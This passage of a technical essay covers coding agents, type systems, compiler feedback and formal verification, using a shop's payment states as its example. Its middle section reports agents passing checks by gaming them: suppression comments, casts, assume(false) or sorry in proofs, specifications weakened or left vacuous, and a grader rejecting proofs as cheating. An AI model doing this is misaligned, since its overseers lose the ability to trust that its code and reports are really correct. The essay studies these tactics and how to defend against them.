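| Average over the 14 combinations | Did not compile | Compiled but failed tests | Passed tests |
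| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No compiler feedback | 65.9% | 8% | 26% |
| Feedback after writing | 20.7% | 20% | 60% |
| Feedback during and after writing | 13.1% | 24% | 63% |

Feedback during writing reduced compile errors in 13 of the 14 combinations and made no difference in the other. The reduction was statistically significant in nine. It gave the best test results in 11 combinations, and some models gained a lot, such as GLM 5.2, which rose from 53.3 to 71.7 percent on the library task. On average, though, feedback during writing added only about 3 percentage points to the share of programs that passed, while ordinary feedback after writing had added 33. Most of the benefit therefore comes from feedback after writing, which coding agents already use.

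Feedback during writing added an average of 135 seconds per task compared with no feedback, while feedback after writing added 233. The earlier messages were also shorter, averaging 5.5 errors instead of 13.8, because the model had less time to build more code on a mistake.

The share of programs that compiled but failed their tests rose from 8 to 24 percent. This doesn't necessarily mean that the feedback made the programs worse, because many would otherwise have failed to compile, and the tests could reveal their other mistakes only once they compiled. With feedback during writing, every program that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote for the library task compiled, but 13.3 percent still failed their tests. If the types don't separate the payment states, a program that allows an early refund can also compile, and the tests will catch the mistake only if one of them tries an early refund.

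### What models repair after an error message

*From LLMs to Agents in Programming* (Kjellberg, Staron and Fotrousi, 2026) measured the ordinary compiler-feedback loop by itself. The study gave 16 models, with 135 million to 70 billion parameters, 699 small programming tasks in C. If the compiler rejected a program, the model received the error message and tried again, up to five attempts in total. The share of programs that compiled rose by between 5.3 and 79.4 percentage points, depending on the model. A Qwen 3 model with 4 billion parameters went from 18.0 to 97.4 percent, a higher share than any larger model reached without the compiler.

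The compiler helped most when its message pointed to the actual problem. On the tasks that improved most, syntax errors fell by 75 percent and references to undefined functions by 87 percent. Cases where the model had written in the wrong language, usually Python, fell by only 44 percent. A C compiler parses Python as faulty C, so it reports punctuation errors and doesn't mention the language.

Kjellberg, Staron and Fotrousi also checked the programs for three tasks by hand, 48 written with the compiler and 48 without. With the compiler, the number of wrong programs fell from 26 to 14, but the number of correct ones rose only from 12 to 16. The rest of the improvement came from programs that compiled but did only part of the task.

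In *Unreliable in Practice*, Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026) classified 86,726 compile and run-time errors that seven models made on programming-contest problems in C, C++, Java and Rust. Missing imports and arguments of the wrong type were the most common compile errors. After a failure, most of the models received the error and could try up to twice more. The researchers counted an error as fixed only if the program then passed all its tests.

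By that standard, for six of the ten kinds of compile error, models fixed between 12.4 and 15.4 percent of cases. They did worse on undeclared variables (5.3 percent), arguments of the wrong type (7.8 percent) and undeclared functions (7.9 percent). Fixing a missing import takes one more line, but fixing an argument of the wrong type can require working out how the rest of the program uses the value.

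These figures look much worse than the 87 percent drop in undefined references that Kjellberg and colleagues found, but the two studies count different things. Kjellberg and colleagues counted an error as gone once the compiler stopped reporting it. Also, about two thirds of their undefined references were just a missing main function, which is easy to add. Most of the models in both studies are small or old by current standards, so the ranking of error types is a better guide than the rates.

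If the shop's refund function accepts only captured payments, the compiler reports a type error when the agent's code tries to refund a payment before capture. The error shows that the call doesn't match the function, and the agent decides which to change. It can replace the refund with a void, or it can widen the function's parameter to accept authorized payments too. Either edit removes the error, so a loop that stops when the code compiles accepts either one. The feedback therefore enforces the refund rule only if the agent can't edit the function's declaration.

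### Typed and dynamic languages

TypeScript, Java and Rust check types before a program runs, while dynamic languages such as Python check them as it runs. There is little direct evidence that agents should write typed code, though the fact that compiler feedback helps models suggests they should.

In *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents*, Peng, Lin and Lee (2026) studied one developer's work on a company's codebase over two 28-day periods. The developer used Claude Opus in the first period and GLM, an open model running on the company's own hardware, in the second. Peng and colleagues counted the commits whose messages contained words such as "fix" or "bug".

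| Model | Fix commits in TypeScript | Fix commits in Python |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | 20 of 48 (41.7%) | 46 of 95 (48.4%) |
| GLM-5.1 and 5.2 | 50 of 79 (63.3%) | 198 of 228 (86.8%) |

They suggest that TypeScript's compiler exposes mistakes during the session, before the mistakes need a separate repair. They also describe the gaps within each period as not significant, which is right for Claude. For GLM, the counts give a chi-square of about 21, against a usual threshold of 3.8, so the gap is too large to be chance if the commits are independent. The commits are not fully independent, because one developer made all of them and repairs often came in long runs.

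The GLM gap is probably real, then, but types may not be the cause. The website used TypeScript for its front end and Python for its servers, so the two groups of commits did different jobs. The company also type-checked its Python projects, running mypy before each push. The count includes repairs to tests and build scripts, which made up 41.6 percent of Claude's fix commits.

Advocates of dynamic languages argue that the code is shorter, so a model uses fewer tokens to write it, and that models have been trained on a great deal of Python. They also argue that an agent can run its tests without first getting the code to compile. The token saving is clearest on tiny exercises, where type declarations can make up much of the program. On larger jobs, such as writing a complete decompressor from the file format's specification, neither dynamic nor static languages consistently do better, and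 the ranking can change with the agent's effort setting.

#### Types, training data and tasks

Comparisons between languages mix the effect of types with the effect of the model's training data. When Kjellberg and colleagues asked models for C code, the models often wrote Python. In a translation that Mündler and colleagues examined, a model called `split` without an argument, which Python allows and TypeScript does not. The compiler caught the mistake, but it came from the model's familiarity with Python.

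Error counts also vary widely among statically typed languages. Of the 52,669 compile failures that Nogueira and colleagues analyzed, 23,416 were in Rust and 6,996 in Java. Rust's compiler rejects more programs by design, and models have probably seen less Rust. Rust programs also produced the most run-time errors, possibly because Rust stops a program that reads past the end of a list, while C may continue with meaningless data. An error count can therefore be higher because the language detects more errors.

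Benchmarks made of short functions leave out the situation where types should help most, which is a change that affects many files. Within a single function, few separate pieces of code can disagree about a type. In a large codebase, a change in one file can break callers in fifty others, and a type checker will list them.

The cleanest way to isolate the effect of types is to change only the type check and keep the language, model and tasks the same. Mündler and colleagues came close to this and found gains of 3.5 to 5 percent in working code on short functions. The same comparison on a large codebase would be more informative for a team choosing its tools.

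### Asking the model for stronger types

Models don't always write types that separate the cases a checker needs to tell apart. In *TypePilot*, Sternfeld, Kucharavy and Dolamic (2025) tried to get stronger types through prompts. They gave three coding models nine small tasks in Scala, a typed language, and compared three methods. The first prompt asked only for the code, and the second also asked the model to use Scala's type system for safety. In the third method, TypePilot, one copy of the model writes the code, another lists the code's weaknesses, and a third rewrites the code, using types to remove them.

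A plain prompt for a function that averages people's ages produced code that accepted negative ages and returned 0 for an empty list. TypePilot's code parsed ages in King's sense, using a separate type that the program can create only from numbers between 0 and 120. The function's result can also be empty.

Five of the tasks were open to injection, where an attacker types commands into an input field and the program runs them. Across the three models, 1 of 15 programs was fully protected with the plain prompt, 6 with the stronger prompt and 14 with TypePilot. The sample is small, and the authors scored it by hand. TypePilot also includes a step that searches for weaknesses, and they didn't test that step without the request for types, so it is unclear how much the types contributed.

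None of the models could consistently write code that compiled in Stainless, a subset of Scala whose tools prove properties of a program. The code often failed to compile because it used features of ordinary Scala that Stainless lacks. Those models are old, and current ones write many machine-checked proofs.

A prompt is not a guardrail, because the model can ignore it, but it can be a quick way to get the types that a guardrail needs. A team could prompt an agent once to give each payment state its own type, have a person review the result, and then protect the file.

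### Measuring invalid transitions directly

None of these studies counts invalid transitions. Most measure compile errors and passed tests, on tasks that mostly have no states to confuse. Nogueira and colleagues left out wrong outputs, such as an early refund that runs without an error message, because judging them requires knowing what the program was meant to do. For the payment, the table of 20 pairs lists what the program should do, so an experiment could count invalid transitions directly.

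The experimenters would write the shop's payment code in three versions that behave identically, all in Rust so that the language stays the same. One would store the status as text and check it at run time, another would use a sum type, and the last would have a separate type for each state. The same agent would then receive the same tickets for each version, including these:

- The refund button fails on new orders.
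- Three features repeat the test "Authorized or Captured", and the code needs tidying.
- The shop needs a new Disputed state.
- Several ordinary requests have nothing to do with the payment rules. They show whether stricter types slow down or prevent good work.

Half of the runs would have compiler feedback and half would not.

A scoring program hidden from the agent would try the same 84 payment sequences that exposed the Paid merge. Any sequence the finished code permits beyond the four legal ones is an invalid transition, and any legal one it doesn't permit is a broken feature. In the version with one type per state, a forbidden sequence normally doesn't compile, so the scoring program would have to compile each sequence separately and count a compile error as a refusal. For the Disputed ticket, the experimenters would first add the new legal moves to the list.

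The experimenters should also keep every intermediate version of the code. These versions show whether a run ended without an invalid transition because the agent never tried one or because the compiler rejected it. They also show whether an agent that ended with an invalid transition got there by changing the type definitions.

To detect a drop in the error rate from 20 to 10 percent with reasonable confidence, the experiment would need about 200 runs for each combination of code version, feedback setting and ticket. It should also use several codebases, since all runs on one codebase share its peculiarities. Training data would still influence the results, because models have seen far more code with a status field than code with one type per state. If the agent also does worse on the ordinary requests in the version with separate types, part of the difference comes from unfamiliarity.

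The results should be reported separately for each ticket, because the types are likely to affect the tickets differently. Separate types should reduce early refunds but may do nothing to prevent the Paid merge. The compiler's error messages could even help the agent complete that merge.

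## Checker overrides and specifications written by the agent

A coding agent that gets a type error can correct its code, change the type, or use an override that makes the checker accept the code as it is. If the agent also writes the specification, it can pass the check without an override by leaving the rule that matters out of the specification.

### What each override removes

Most checkers offer overrides because they reject some correct programs and cannot examine everything a program depends on.

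| Tool | Override | Why it exists | What it removes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TypeScript | The type `any` | Teams can add types to old JavaScript gradually | Almost all checks on the value and on whatever the program computes from it |
| TypeScript | A cast, such as `x as Captured` | The programmer may know more than the compiler | The check that the value really has that type |
| TypeScript | `@ts-ignore` and `@ts-expect-error` comments | Some correct code fails the type check | Every type error on the next line |
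| Rust | `unsafe` code | The compiler cannot check C libraries or direct memory access | The compiler's guarantee that memory use is valid |
| Verus | `assume` and `admit` | An engineer can work on one part of a proof at a time | The proof of one fact or goal |
| Verus | `external_body` | Some functions depend on software or hardware that Verus cannot examine | The check that the function keeps its promise |
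| Lean | `sorry` and `axiom` | Proofs take time to finish, and all proofs start from some assumptions | The proof of that statement, and of everything that relies on it |

The type `any` is the broadest override in TypeScript because it spreads. If `payment` has type `any`, the compiler accepts `payment.refund()` and gives the result type `any` too. A value can have type `any` without anyone writing `any` in the code, because `JSON.parse` returns it.

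A cast affects one expression. If authorized and captured payments have different `kind` fields, the compiler rejects a direct cast from one to the other. But its error message suggests converting the value to `unknown` first, and then the cast compiles. The compiler therefore suggests the override to the agent, much as Rust's compiler suggests a catch-all branch.

After someone fixes the error that a `@ts-ignore` comment suppresses, the comment stays in place and can hide a new error later. `@ts-expect-error` causes an error of its own once there is nothing left to suppress, so somebody has to remove it.

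Rust's `unsafe` keyword leaves the type checker on but permits a few extra operations that the programmer must use correctly. One of them copies any value byte by byte, even a captured payment whose type has no copy operation, and the shop could then refund both copies. Much unsafe code exists to call C libraries. *Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings* (2026) studied the use of language-model agents to audit such code, so agents can also help find faulty overrides.

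Verus, a verifier for Rust, checks each function against a precondition, which callers must meet, and a postcondition, which must hold when the function returns. *TLA-Verus* (Strelbytska, Mészáros and colleagues, 2026) explains that Verus's overrides exist to state trusted facts about things outside the verified code, such as hardware and libraries. The shop could reasonably use one of these overrides, `external_body`, for the function that contacts the bank. Inside a proof, overrides can make the result meaningless. For example, `assume(false)` adds a contradiction to the known facts, and any statement follows from a contradiction.

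### Overrides in agents' code

In *AgenticTyper*, Pohle (2026) counted the suppression comments that agents added to old JavaScript projects. The agents, which used Claude Sonnet 4.5, had to set up type checking without changing what the programs do. After each edit, a hook converted the file to plain JavaScript, compared the result with the original output and alerted the agent to any difference. When an agent could not remove an error without changing the program's behavior, it added `@ts-expect-error` with a note that either marked a bug for human review or explained why the code was valid.

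On two company codebases totaling 81,000 lines, the agents dealt with 633 type errors in 20 minutes for $25. The same job had taken an experienced developer a full working day. The agents left about 409 suppression comments, and Pohle counted 383 as necessary and 26 as avoidable. In some of the avoidable cases, the agent suppressed an error everywhere the program used a faulty value instead of at the single place that caused it.

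These codebases now pass the type check with hundreds of suppressed errors in them. That is a reasonable start for old code, because the suppressions are visible and the checker still reports new errors elsewhere. But Pohle's instructions told the agents when to suppress an error, so the count can't be used to estimate how often agents do it unprompted. Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for `any`.

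*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 43 software projects in Lean with 2,705 specifications and required them to write the code and prove that it met every specification. The strongest agent, GPT-5.5 at a high reasoning setting, finished 27 projects and proved about 87 percent of the specifications. The grader rejected 14 percent of the specifications it did not prove as cheating, or roughly 2 percent of the total. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 left about 78 percent of their unfinished specifications with no proof, so they had fewer chances to cheat. A stronger agent may therefore need checks for cheating more than a weaker one.

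### Finding and limiting overrides

A project can forbid some overrides. In Rust, the line `#![forbid(unsafe_code)]` bans unsafe code throughout a package, and code further down cannot lift the ban. In TypeScript, the compiler option `noImplicitAny` reports variables whose type would otherwise default to `any`. ESLint, a common style checker, has optional rules against `any` and suppression comments. It also has its own suppression comments, so the merge check should run it with the option that ignores them. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), which tests how well models write verified programs, sets its proof checkers to reject `assume(false)` and `sorry`.

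A total ban on overrides doesn't work for a project that already has legitimate ones. Strelbytska and colleagues instead compare the files before and after the agent's work and reject any new override. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) uses a similar comparison, and gives an example of a model putting the postcondition it was supposed to prove into an `assume` statement. Similarly, in TypeScript, the merge check can count suppression comments and require a person's approval for any change that adds one.

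An override should also be as narrow as possible. SonarQube, a tool that checks Java code, can ignore the warnings on one line or one rule throughout a method or class. *CodeCureAgent* (2025), an agent that repairs such warnings, is instructed to prefer the single-line override, because the wider form can hide warnings about code added later.

Proofs need a further check because they can rely on assumptions in other files. Lean's command `#print axioms` lists every axiom that a theorem depends on, directly or through other theorems, and shows an unfinished proof as `sorryAx`. Ordinary Lean proofs rely on at most three standard axioms, so any other entry needs an explanation. Ye and colleagues reject proofs that depend on an axiom outside an approved list. Their grader also looks for misuse of Lean's `implemented_by` feature, which makes the compiled program run a different function from the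 one in the proof and is not covered by `#print axioms`. For Rocq, another proof language, the audit in *Inductive Deductive Synthesis* (2026) requires no unfinished proofs, no axioms, a successful build from scratch and an unchanged specification.

### Proving the wrong statement

Code can pass all of these checks and still be wrong, because a proof or model check establishes only the statement that someone wrote. Fedorin (2026), in *So You Want to Build a Mainstream Formally Verifiable Language*, points out that a program can match its specification perfectly even when the specification doesn't fit its purpose. A programming language can do little to prevent this, because the purpose lies outside the program.

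An invariant can be vacuous, meaning that it holds only because the situation it covers never arises. Suppose the agent writes this invariant for the payment model:

```
RefundAfterCapture == state = "Refund" => captured = 100
```

The model calls the state "Refunded", so no payment is ever in state "Refund" and the invariant cannot fail. TLC gives no warning because it treats state names as plain text. If this is the only invariant and the agent also widens the refund action to accept authorized payments, TLC finds six states and no violation, even though in one of them the shop has refunded $100 and captured nothing. The same thing happens if an agent renames a state in the model's actions but not in the invariant.

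A precondition can be so strong that it excludes the cases that matter. Suppose the agent has widened the refund function and must now show in Verus that refunds never exceed captures:

```rust
fn refund(p: Payment) -> (r: Payment)
    requires
        p.status == Status::Authorized || p.status == Status::Captured,
        p.captured == 100,
    ensures
        r.refunded <= r.captured,
```

The `requires` lines are the precondition and the `ensures` line is the postcondition. The function sends the customer $100 and sets `refunded` to 100. Verus accepts it because any payment that meets the precondition has $100 captured. But the shop has captured nothing from an authorized payment, so no authorized payment can meet the precondition. The proof therefore doesn't cover early refunds, although it appears to.

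If Verus also checks the order page, it reports an error where the page calls the function, because it cannot prove from the page's code that `captured` is 100. If the order page is ordinary Rust that Verus does not check, the call goes through and the shop loses $100. A team that verifies only part of its code should therefore test preconditions at run time wherever unverified code calls verified code.

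Models also write impossible conditions when translating mathematics. *FaithformBench* (2026) tests systems that translate mathematics into Lean by giving them deliberately wrong reasoning steps. Tolmach and Klaus describe a step that wrongly concludes from 3^x = 5 that 3^(x+2) = 51, when the correct value is 45. A model trained for such translation declared x to be a natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on). No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so Lean can prove the false conclusion. All the specially trained models often hid the input's error in this way, while general-purpose models did so much less.

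### How often models write unfaithful specifications

*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) had models translate 227 university-level mathematical statements into Lean. A translation counted as faithful if it compiled and language-model judges gave it at least 9 out of 10 for matching the original. People or stronger models then reviewed the translations that compiled but scored lower.

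| System | Compiled | Accepted as faithful | Real errors among rejections |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2, one attempt | 23.8% | 19.8% | 7 of 9 |
| GPT-5.2 agent with Lean feedback and other tools | 87.2% | 57.7% | 54 of 67 |
| GPT-6 Astra, one attempt | 94.3% | 83.3% | 1 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, one attempt | 96.0% | 83.3% | 3 of 29 |

In one translation error, the original statement was that any nonempty set of matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. Lean's mathematical library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets every condition in the translation but does not contain the identity.

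When Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 compiler feedback as its only tool, the number of translations that compiled rose from 54 to 203, while the number that judges accepted as faithful rose from 45 to 127. The number that compiled but were rejected rose from 9 to 76. An agent that repairs its specification until the errors stop can end up with one that no longer matches what the user meant.

The reviewers found few errors by the two newest models, and most rejections of their translations came from mistakes by the judge or flaws in the original statements. The true error rate may be somewhat higher, because the review misses about one error in six, it did not cover accepted translations, and Claude Opus 5.5 helped review its own work. The textbooks are also public, so the models may have seen them in training. Still, the GPT-5.2 agent's error rate is clearly out of date for current models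 on this kind of task.

In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) had models write specifications (preconditions and postconditions) for 581 programming-contest problems. They ran each specification on valid and invalid inputs and on right and wrong outputs, including inputs that contestants had designed to break each other's programs. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 77.8 percent of the specifications right, compared with 57.8 percent for GPT-5.3 Codex and 51.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. All three models date from early 2026, so current models probably do better.

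The errors fell into three groups: missing conditions on the input, postconditions that accepted wrong outputs, and postconditions that rejected right ones. For example, the task might be to find the first position of a number in a sorted list. A precondition that checks only the list's length allows an unsorted list. A postcondition that leaves out "first" accepts any position where the number occurs, and one that always requires a position rejects the correct answer when the number isn't in the list.

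Writing the specification was often harder than writing the program. Agarwal and colleagues had comparable code for 187 of the problems where GPT-5.3 Codex got the specification wrong, and the model had solved 153 of these correctly in Python. Its specification score would have been 76.6 percent instead of 57.8 if the tests had used only valid inputs and correct outputs, so tests also need to check that a specification rejects invalid inputs and wrong outputs.

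Sometimes a program passes verification with hardly any specification. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) rebuilt a published system that writes programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, and ran it with Claude Opus 4.7. On one benchmark, Dafny accepted 99.1 percent of the programs, but only 5.3 percent of the accepted programs had any postcondition, and only 1.9 percent had one that used a definition from the separate specification. The cause was the system's prompt, whose example had no postcondition. Vempaty and colleagues stress that a postcondition can be meaningful without using such a definition. Using one doesn't guarantee a correct program either. Every program in their own system has a postcondition that uses one, but between 11 and 15 percent of the verified programs failed hidden tests.

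Models also write TLA+ specifications that check little or nothing. In *TLA+-Bench* (2026), only 12 of the 30 model-written specifications that passed TLC reached more than one state and checked something substantial about the system's behavior. When Strelbytska and colleagues had agents translate TLA+ models into Verus, 1,235 of 13,608 translations (9 percent) were trivial or vacuous, leaving an agent nothing to prove.

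### Testing the specification itself

An engineer can test whether an invariant is vacuous by having TLC check a claim that should be false, as in Brooker's lock model. For the invariant above, the claim is that no payment is ever in the state "Refund". If TLC finds no counterexample, the invariant is vacuous.

A broader method deliberately breaks the code and checks whether verification then fails. If the changed program still verifies, the specification may be too weak. Amaral and Mendes (2025), in *MutDafny*, built a tool that makes 40 kinds of small change to Dafny programs, some modelled on real bug fixes. They ran it on 794 programs and examined by hand some of the changes that still passed verification. They found five weak specifications in real projects, about one for every 241 lines of code they examined.

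The three moves that the Paid merge permits are good errors to introduce deliberately into the payment model to test its invariants. NoOverRefund catches only the early refund, so the engineer learns, before any agent makes the same mistakes, that the model needs more invariants.

Some deliberate errors are harmless, so a person has to look at the ones that go undetected. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026) gives the example of a problem with several right answers, where the change may replace one right answer with another.

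A test for vacuous specifications is more informative when it changes the model's actions and keeps the invariant. *TLA+-Bench* instead keeps the model and replaces the invariant with the constant TRUE, then calls the original vacuous if TLC still succeeds. Only 5 of the 30 specifications survived, and 12 of the others had no safety invariant to replace. This result is hard to interpret, because a model that passes with an invariant will normally pass without it too. *TLA-Prover* (2026), which trains a language model to write TLA+, uses a mutation test to deny credit for invariants that are always true, but the test misses invariants that can fail and still don't cover the behavior that matters.

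The opposite test uses examples known to be correct. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, found that models judged solutions fairly well but wrote test suites that accepted only 19 to 42 percent of correct solutions, partly because they invented requirements. The models had one attempt and no time to reason, so agents may do better. Discarding any test suite that rejected a known-correct solution helped. The shop can run the same check with its four legal payment sequences and past payments from its database. The strong precondition on `refund` fails this test if the examples include an authorized payment, because it rejects a payment the function is supposed to accept.

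A specification can also be impossible to meet. Ye and colleagues let agents submit a proof that no program could satisfy a specification, or that several specifications contradict each other. While building their benchmark, they found that such proofs exposed errors their manual reviews had missed. Vempaty and colleagues add a structural check that takes less than 10 milliseconds per component and rejects Dafny code whose postconditions never mention the separate specification.

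### Who may change the specification

These tests lose their value if the agent can edit the specification to fit its code. Ye and colleagues transfer only the parts the agent may edit into a fresh copy of the project before grading, so changes elsewhere have no effect. Strelbytska and colleagues go further and use three separate computer accounts, one for the agent that writes the proof, one for the agent that reviews it, and one for a set of scripts. Only the scripts can merge the work, after the automatic checks and the reviewing agent have both accepted it.

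An ordinary team can get much of this protection by having the merge check read certain files from the main branch instead of from the agent's change. These include the invariants, the payment table, the list of approved axioms, and the settings of the compiler and style checker. A person then approves any change to these files, as with the file of payment types.

The agent also needs a legitimate way to report that a specification is wrong, or it may get stuck on an impossible task. In Strelbytska and colleagues' system, the agent can claim that a property is false, and the reviewing agent then retraces the counterexample. In one run, the reviewer rejected such a claim, and the first agent then proved the property.

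A second language model is a useful reviewer but cannot replace a person. When Agarwal and colleagues had GPT-5.3 Codex judge 191 of its own faulty specifications, it approved 49. Human reviewers can also overlook missing requirements. As Chen and colleagues explain, they can challenge a wrong requirement on the page, but to find a missing one they have to work out the whole list again. It is therefore better for the person to write down the important rules before reading the agent's version. For the payment, this takes a few minutes with the table of 20 pairs.

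### Evidence files for requirements that resist formalization

Some requirements are hard to state mathematically. Niko Matsakis (2026), in *'Trust but verify'; or, 'the correctness ratchet'*, gives the example of a warning that must be prominent on every relevant form. A proof can also take more effort than preventing the mistake is worth, and exact rules can get in the way early in a project. For such cases, Matsakis lets an agent judge whether the code meets the requirement, but requires it to record its reasoning and the inputs it relied on in an evidence file.

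The merge check confirms that the evidence file exists and that the recorded inputs still match the project. It is quick and deterministic. If someone changes an input, the check fails until an agent reconsiders the requirement. The check cannot verify that the reasoning is sound, but other agents can reread it later and may find mistakes the first agent missed. Matsakis expects this to improve the software over time, but gives no measurements yet.

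Matsakis's small tool Habeas Codicem applies the method to requirements in a project's documentation. It adds a test that passes only if an agent has explained how the code meets each requirement. Its instructions tell the agent to consult a person before editing a requirement.

The method could help catch an agent combining Voided and Refunded into one state, which the equivalence test allows. The shop might require that customers can tell whether it returned their money or never took it. The evidence file would list the definition of the payment states and the page that shows them to customers. If an agent replaced the two states with Closed, the definition would no longer match the recorded input, and the merge check would fail. The agent could still pass by writing a poor justification, but the reviewer would see that the evidence file for a plain-English requirement had changed.

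The check detects changes only in the listed inputs. Habeas Codicem reduces the risk of missing a change by requiring the evidence file to include every function and test the project has labelled as belonging to the requirement, so somebody has to keep those labels up to date.

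## Evidence from verified software projects

Engineers have been building software with machine-checked proofs since the 2000s, and outsiders have had years to look for bugs in it. Their findings show how well the guarantees held up and where bugs remained. Each proof covers only the properties it states, so a program proven never to crash could still issue a refund too early.

### seL4: C code that follows a state machine

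seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls access to the memory and the processor. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, proved that its C code refines an abstract state machine, so the code makes only transitions that the machine permits. The kernel has 8,700 lines of C, and the proof has about 200,000 lines, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025).

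The abstract machine leaves some choices open. For instance, it allows the kernel to run any program that is ready next, while the C code chooses by a fixed rule. The proof still holds because the rule always picks one of the allowed programs.

The proof uncovered 144 bugs in the C code that earlier testing had missed. Many were typos, or places where a programmer had misread the specification or forgotten to update the code after a change. One bug involved interrupts on ARM processors, where the hardware returns 255 when no interrupt is waiting. The kernel compared the result with zero in one place, so it would have treated 255 as a real interrupt.

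The 2009 seL4 proof assumed that the C compiler, about 600 lines of assembly code, the kernel's boot code and the hardware were correct. In 2013, Sewell, Myreen and Klein removed the need to trust the compiler by checking that the compiled program matches the C code. The specification didn't cover how long operations take, so the kernel could meet it and still let programs leak information to each other through shared hardware such as caches. Ge, Yarom and colleagues demonstrated these leaks in *Time Protection* (2019) and added mechanisms to the kernel to close them.

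Nearly all of seL4's result concerns state transitions, so it is the closest match to what a payment team would want from a proof.

### CompCert and six years of random tests

Xavier Leroy developed CompCert, a C compiler, and proved that each compiled program behaves as its source program allows. The proof treats each program as a state machine and shows, at each compiler stage, that the steps of the translated program correspond to steps of the original. The proof has eight times as many lines as the compiler, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025).

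In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested CompCert in the same way as ordinary compilers. They used their tool, Csmith, to generate random C programs, compiled each one with several compilers and compared the results. If one compiler's program printed a different answer from the others, that compiler was probably wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, and every compiler they tested silently produced wrong code for some program.

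CompCert also had wrong-code bugs at first. They were in the front end, the part that reads the source file, which had no proof at the time. Another fault arose because the processor description that the proof relied on omitted a limit on the size of a number in an instruction. CompCert generated an instruction that exceeded this limit, but the assembler, the next tool in the chain, rejected it, so the error did no damage.

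After CompCert's front end was fixed, Csmith tested the compiler for about six years of processor time without finding a case where it generated wrong code. Csmith found no bugs in the middle of CompCert, though it had found bugs there in every other compiler it tested. This is unusually good evidence that the proof works, because the same test ran on both verified and unverified compilers.

CompCert's theorem does not establish that the source program is correct. If the shop's C code refunds authorized payments, the compiled program will too.

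### IronFleet, Verdi and sixteen bugs

Distributed systems, which run on several computers that exchange messages, are closer to the shop and its payment service. IronFleet and Verdi, both from 2015, were among the first such systems with proofs that covered the running code.

For *IronFleet*, Hawblitzel, Howell and colleagues at Microsoft Research wrote two systems in Dafny, one that keeps copies of a service in agreement and one that stores data across several servers. Each is specified as a single state machine with no network, as if one perfect computer did all the work. The team proved that the message protocol refines this machine and that each server's code refines the protocol. They also proved that a client eventually gets an answer if the network eventually delivers messages.

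In *Verdi*, by Wilcox, Woos and colleagues, a programmer first proves a program correct under easy conditions, such as on a single server that never fails. A verified transformation then produces a version that tolerates failures. One such transformation uses the Raft protocol to copy the program onto several servers.

In both projects, nearly all the proofs are about which transitions can happen. The teams trusted the specification, the verification tools, and a layer of ordinary code that connects the verified program to the network and the disk.

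*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs found by reviewing and testing these two systems and a third, a verified data store called Chapar.

| Where the bug was | Bugs | What could go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Code connecting the verified program to the network, disk or clients | 11 | A crash while saving a snapshot could lose data |
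| Specification | 3 | IronFleet's did not require the system to carry out each request exactly once |
| Verification tools | 2 | An incorrect program could pass the check |

The researchers found no bugs in the protocols, where unverified distributed systems often fail. The proofs had worked as intended, but users of the software could still lose data.

The missing "exactly once" rule would be expensive for a shop, because customers' browsers and payment services resend requests when a response is late. If the specification doesn't forbid processing the same refund request twice, a change that removes the protection against duplicates can still pass verification.

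Most of the 16 bugs were where verified code meets unverified code, so Fonseca and colleagues built a testing tool that focuses on that boundary. It automatically detects 13 of the 16, which suggests that ordinary tests complement a proof well when they target the code the proof doesn't cover.

### Amazon: checking designs before writing code

Amazon's cloud division took a cheaper route. Newcombe, Rath and colleagues (2015), in *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods*, describe engineers who modelled designs in TLA+ or in PlusCal, a notation that translates to TLA+, and ran TLC on them. They proved nothing about the code. The paper lists these results:

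| System | Lines in the model | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Network algorithm in the storage service S3 | 804 | Two bugs, and more in proposed optimizations |
| Redistribution of data in S3 | 645 | One bug, and another in the first proposed fix |
| Replication and group membership in the database DynamoDB | 939 | Three bugs, some needing 35 steps to appear |
| Volume management in the disk service EBS | 102 | Three bugs |
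| A data structure in an internal lock manager | 223 | More confidence, but it missed a liveness bug because nobody checked liveness |
| Replication and reconfiguration in the lock manager | 318 | One bug, and support for an aggressive optimization |

These results all concern state transitions. TLC's search found a DynamoDB bug that careful design review and testing had missed. The bug could lose data, but only if failures and recoveries happened in a particular order over 35 steps. In the S3 case, TLC also rejected a fix that engineers had thought was correct. A coding agent's fixes need to be model-checked too.

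Brooker and Desai (2025) report in *Systems Correctness Practices at Amazon Web Services* that Amazon's teams now use P as well as TLA+, partly because programmers find its state machines more familiar. The teams used P when they changed S3 so that a read straight after a write always returns the new data. They also check logs from tests and live systems against P specifications, which helps them find places where the code departs from the design. Some teams use Kani to directly check the code that separates one customer from another.

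Brooker and Desai report that formal models also make systems faster, because engineers are more willing to try optimizations that a checker can verify. In the Aurora database, a model helped engineers reduce the network round trips needed to commit a transaction from 2 to 1.5.

The evidence is weak because people who introduced these methods at Amazon wrote both accounts, and neither compares modelled systems with similar ones that had no model. Code can also diverge from a correct design, as DynamoDB's outage in October 2025 showed.

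### Rust in Android: one state machine for every program

Android, Google's phone operating system, provides the largest body of evidence for a type system, in this case Rust's. Part of that type system enforces a small state machine for memory, in which a program may read, write or free a block only while it is allocated. Reading a block after freeing it is an invalid transition, like capturing a payment after voiding it, and freeing it twice is like refunding twice. Rust's compiler rejects both memory errors, just as it rejects a second refund in the typestate version.

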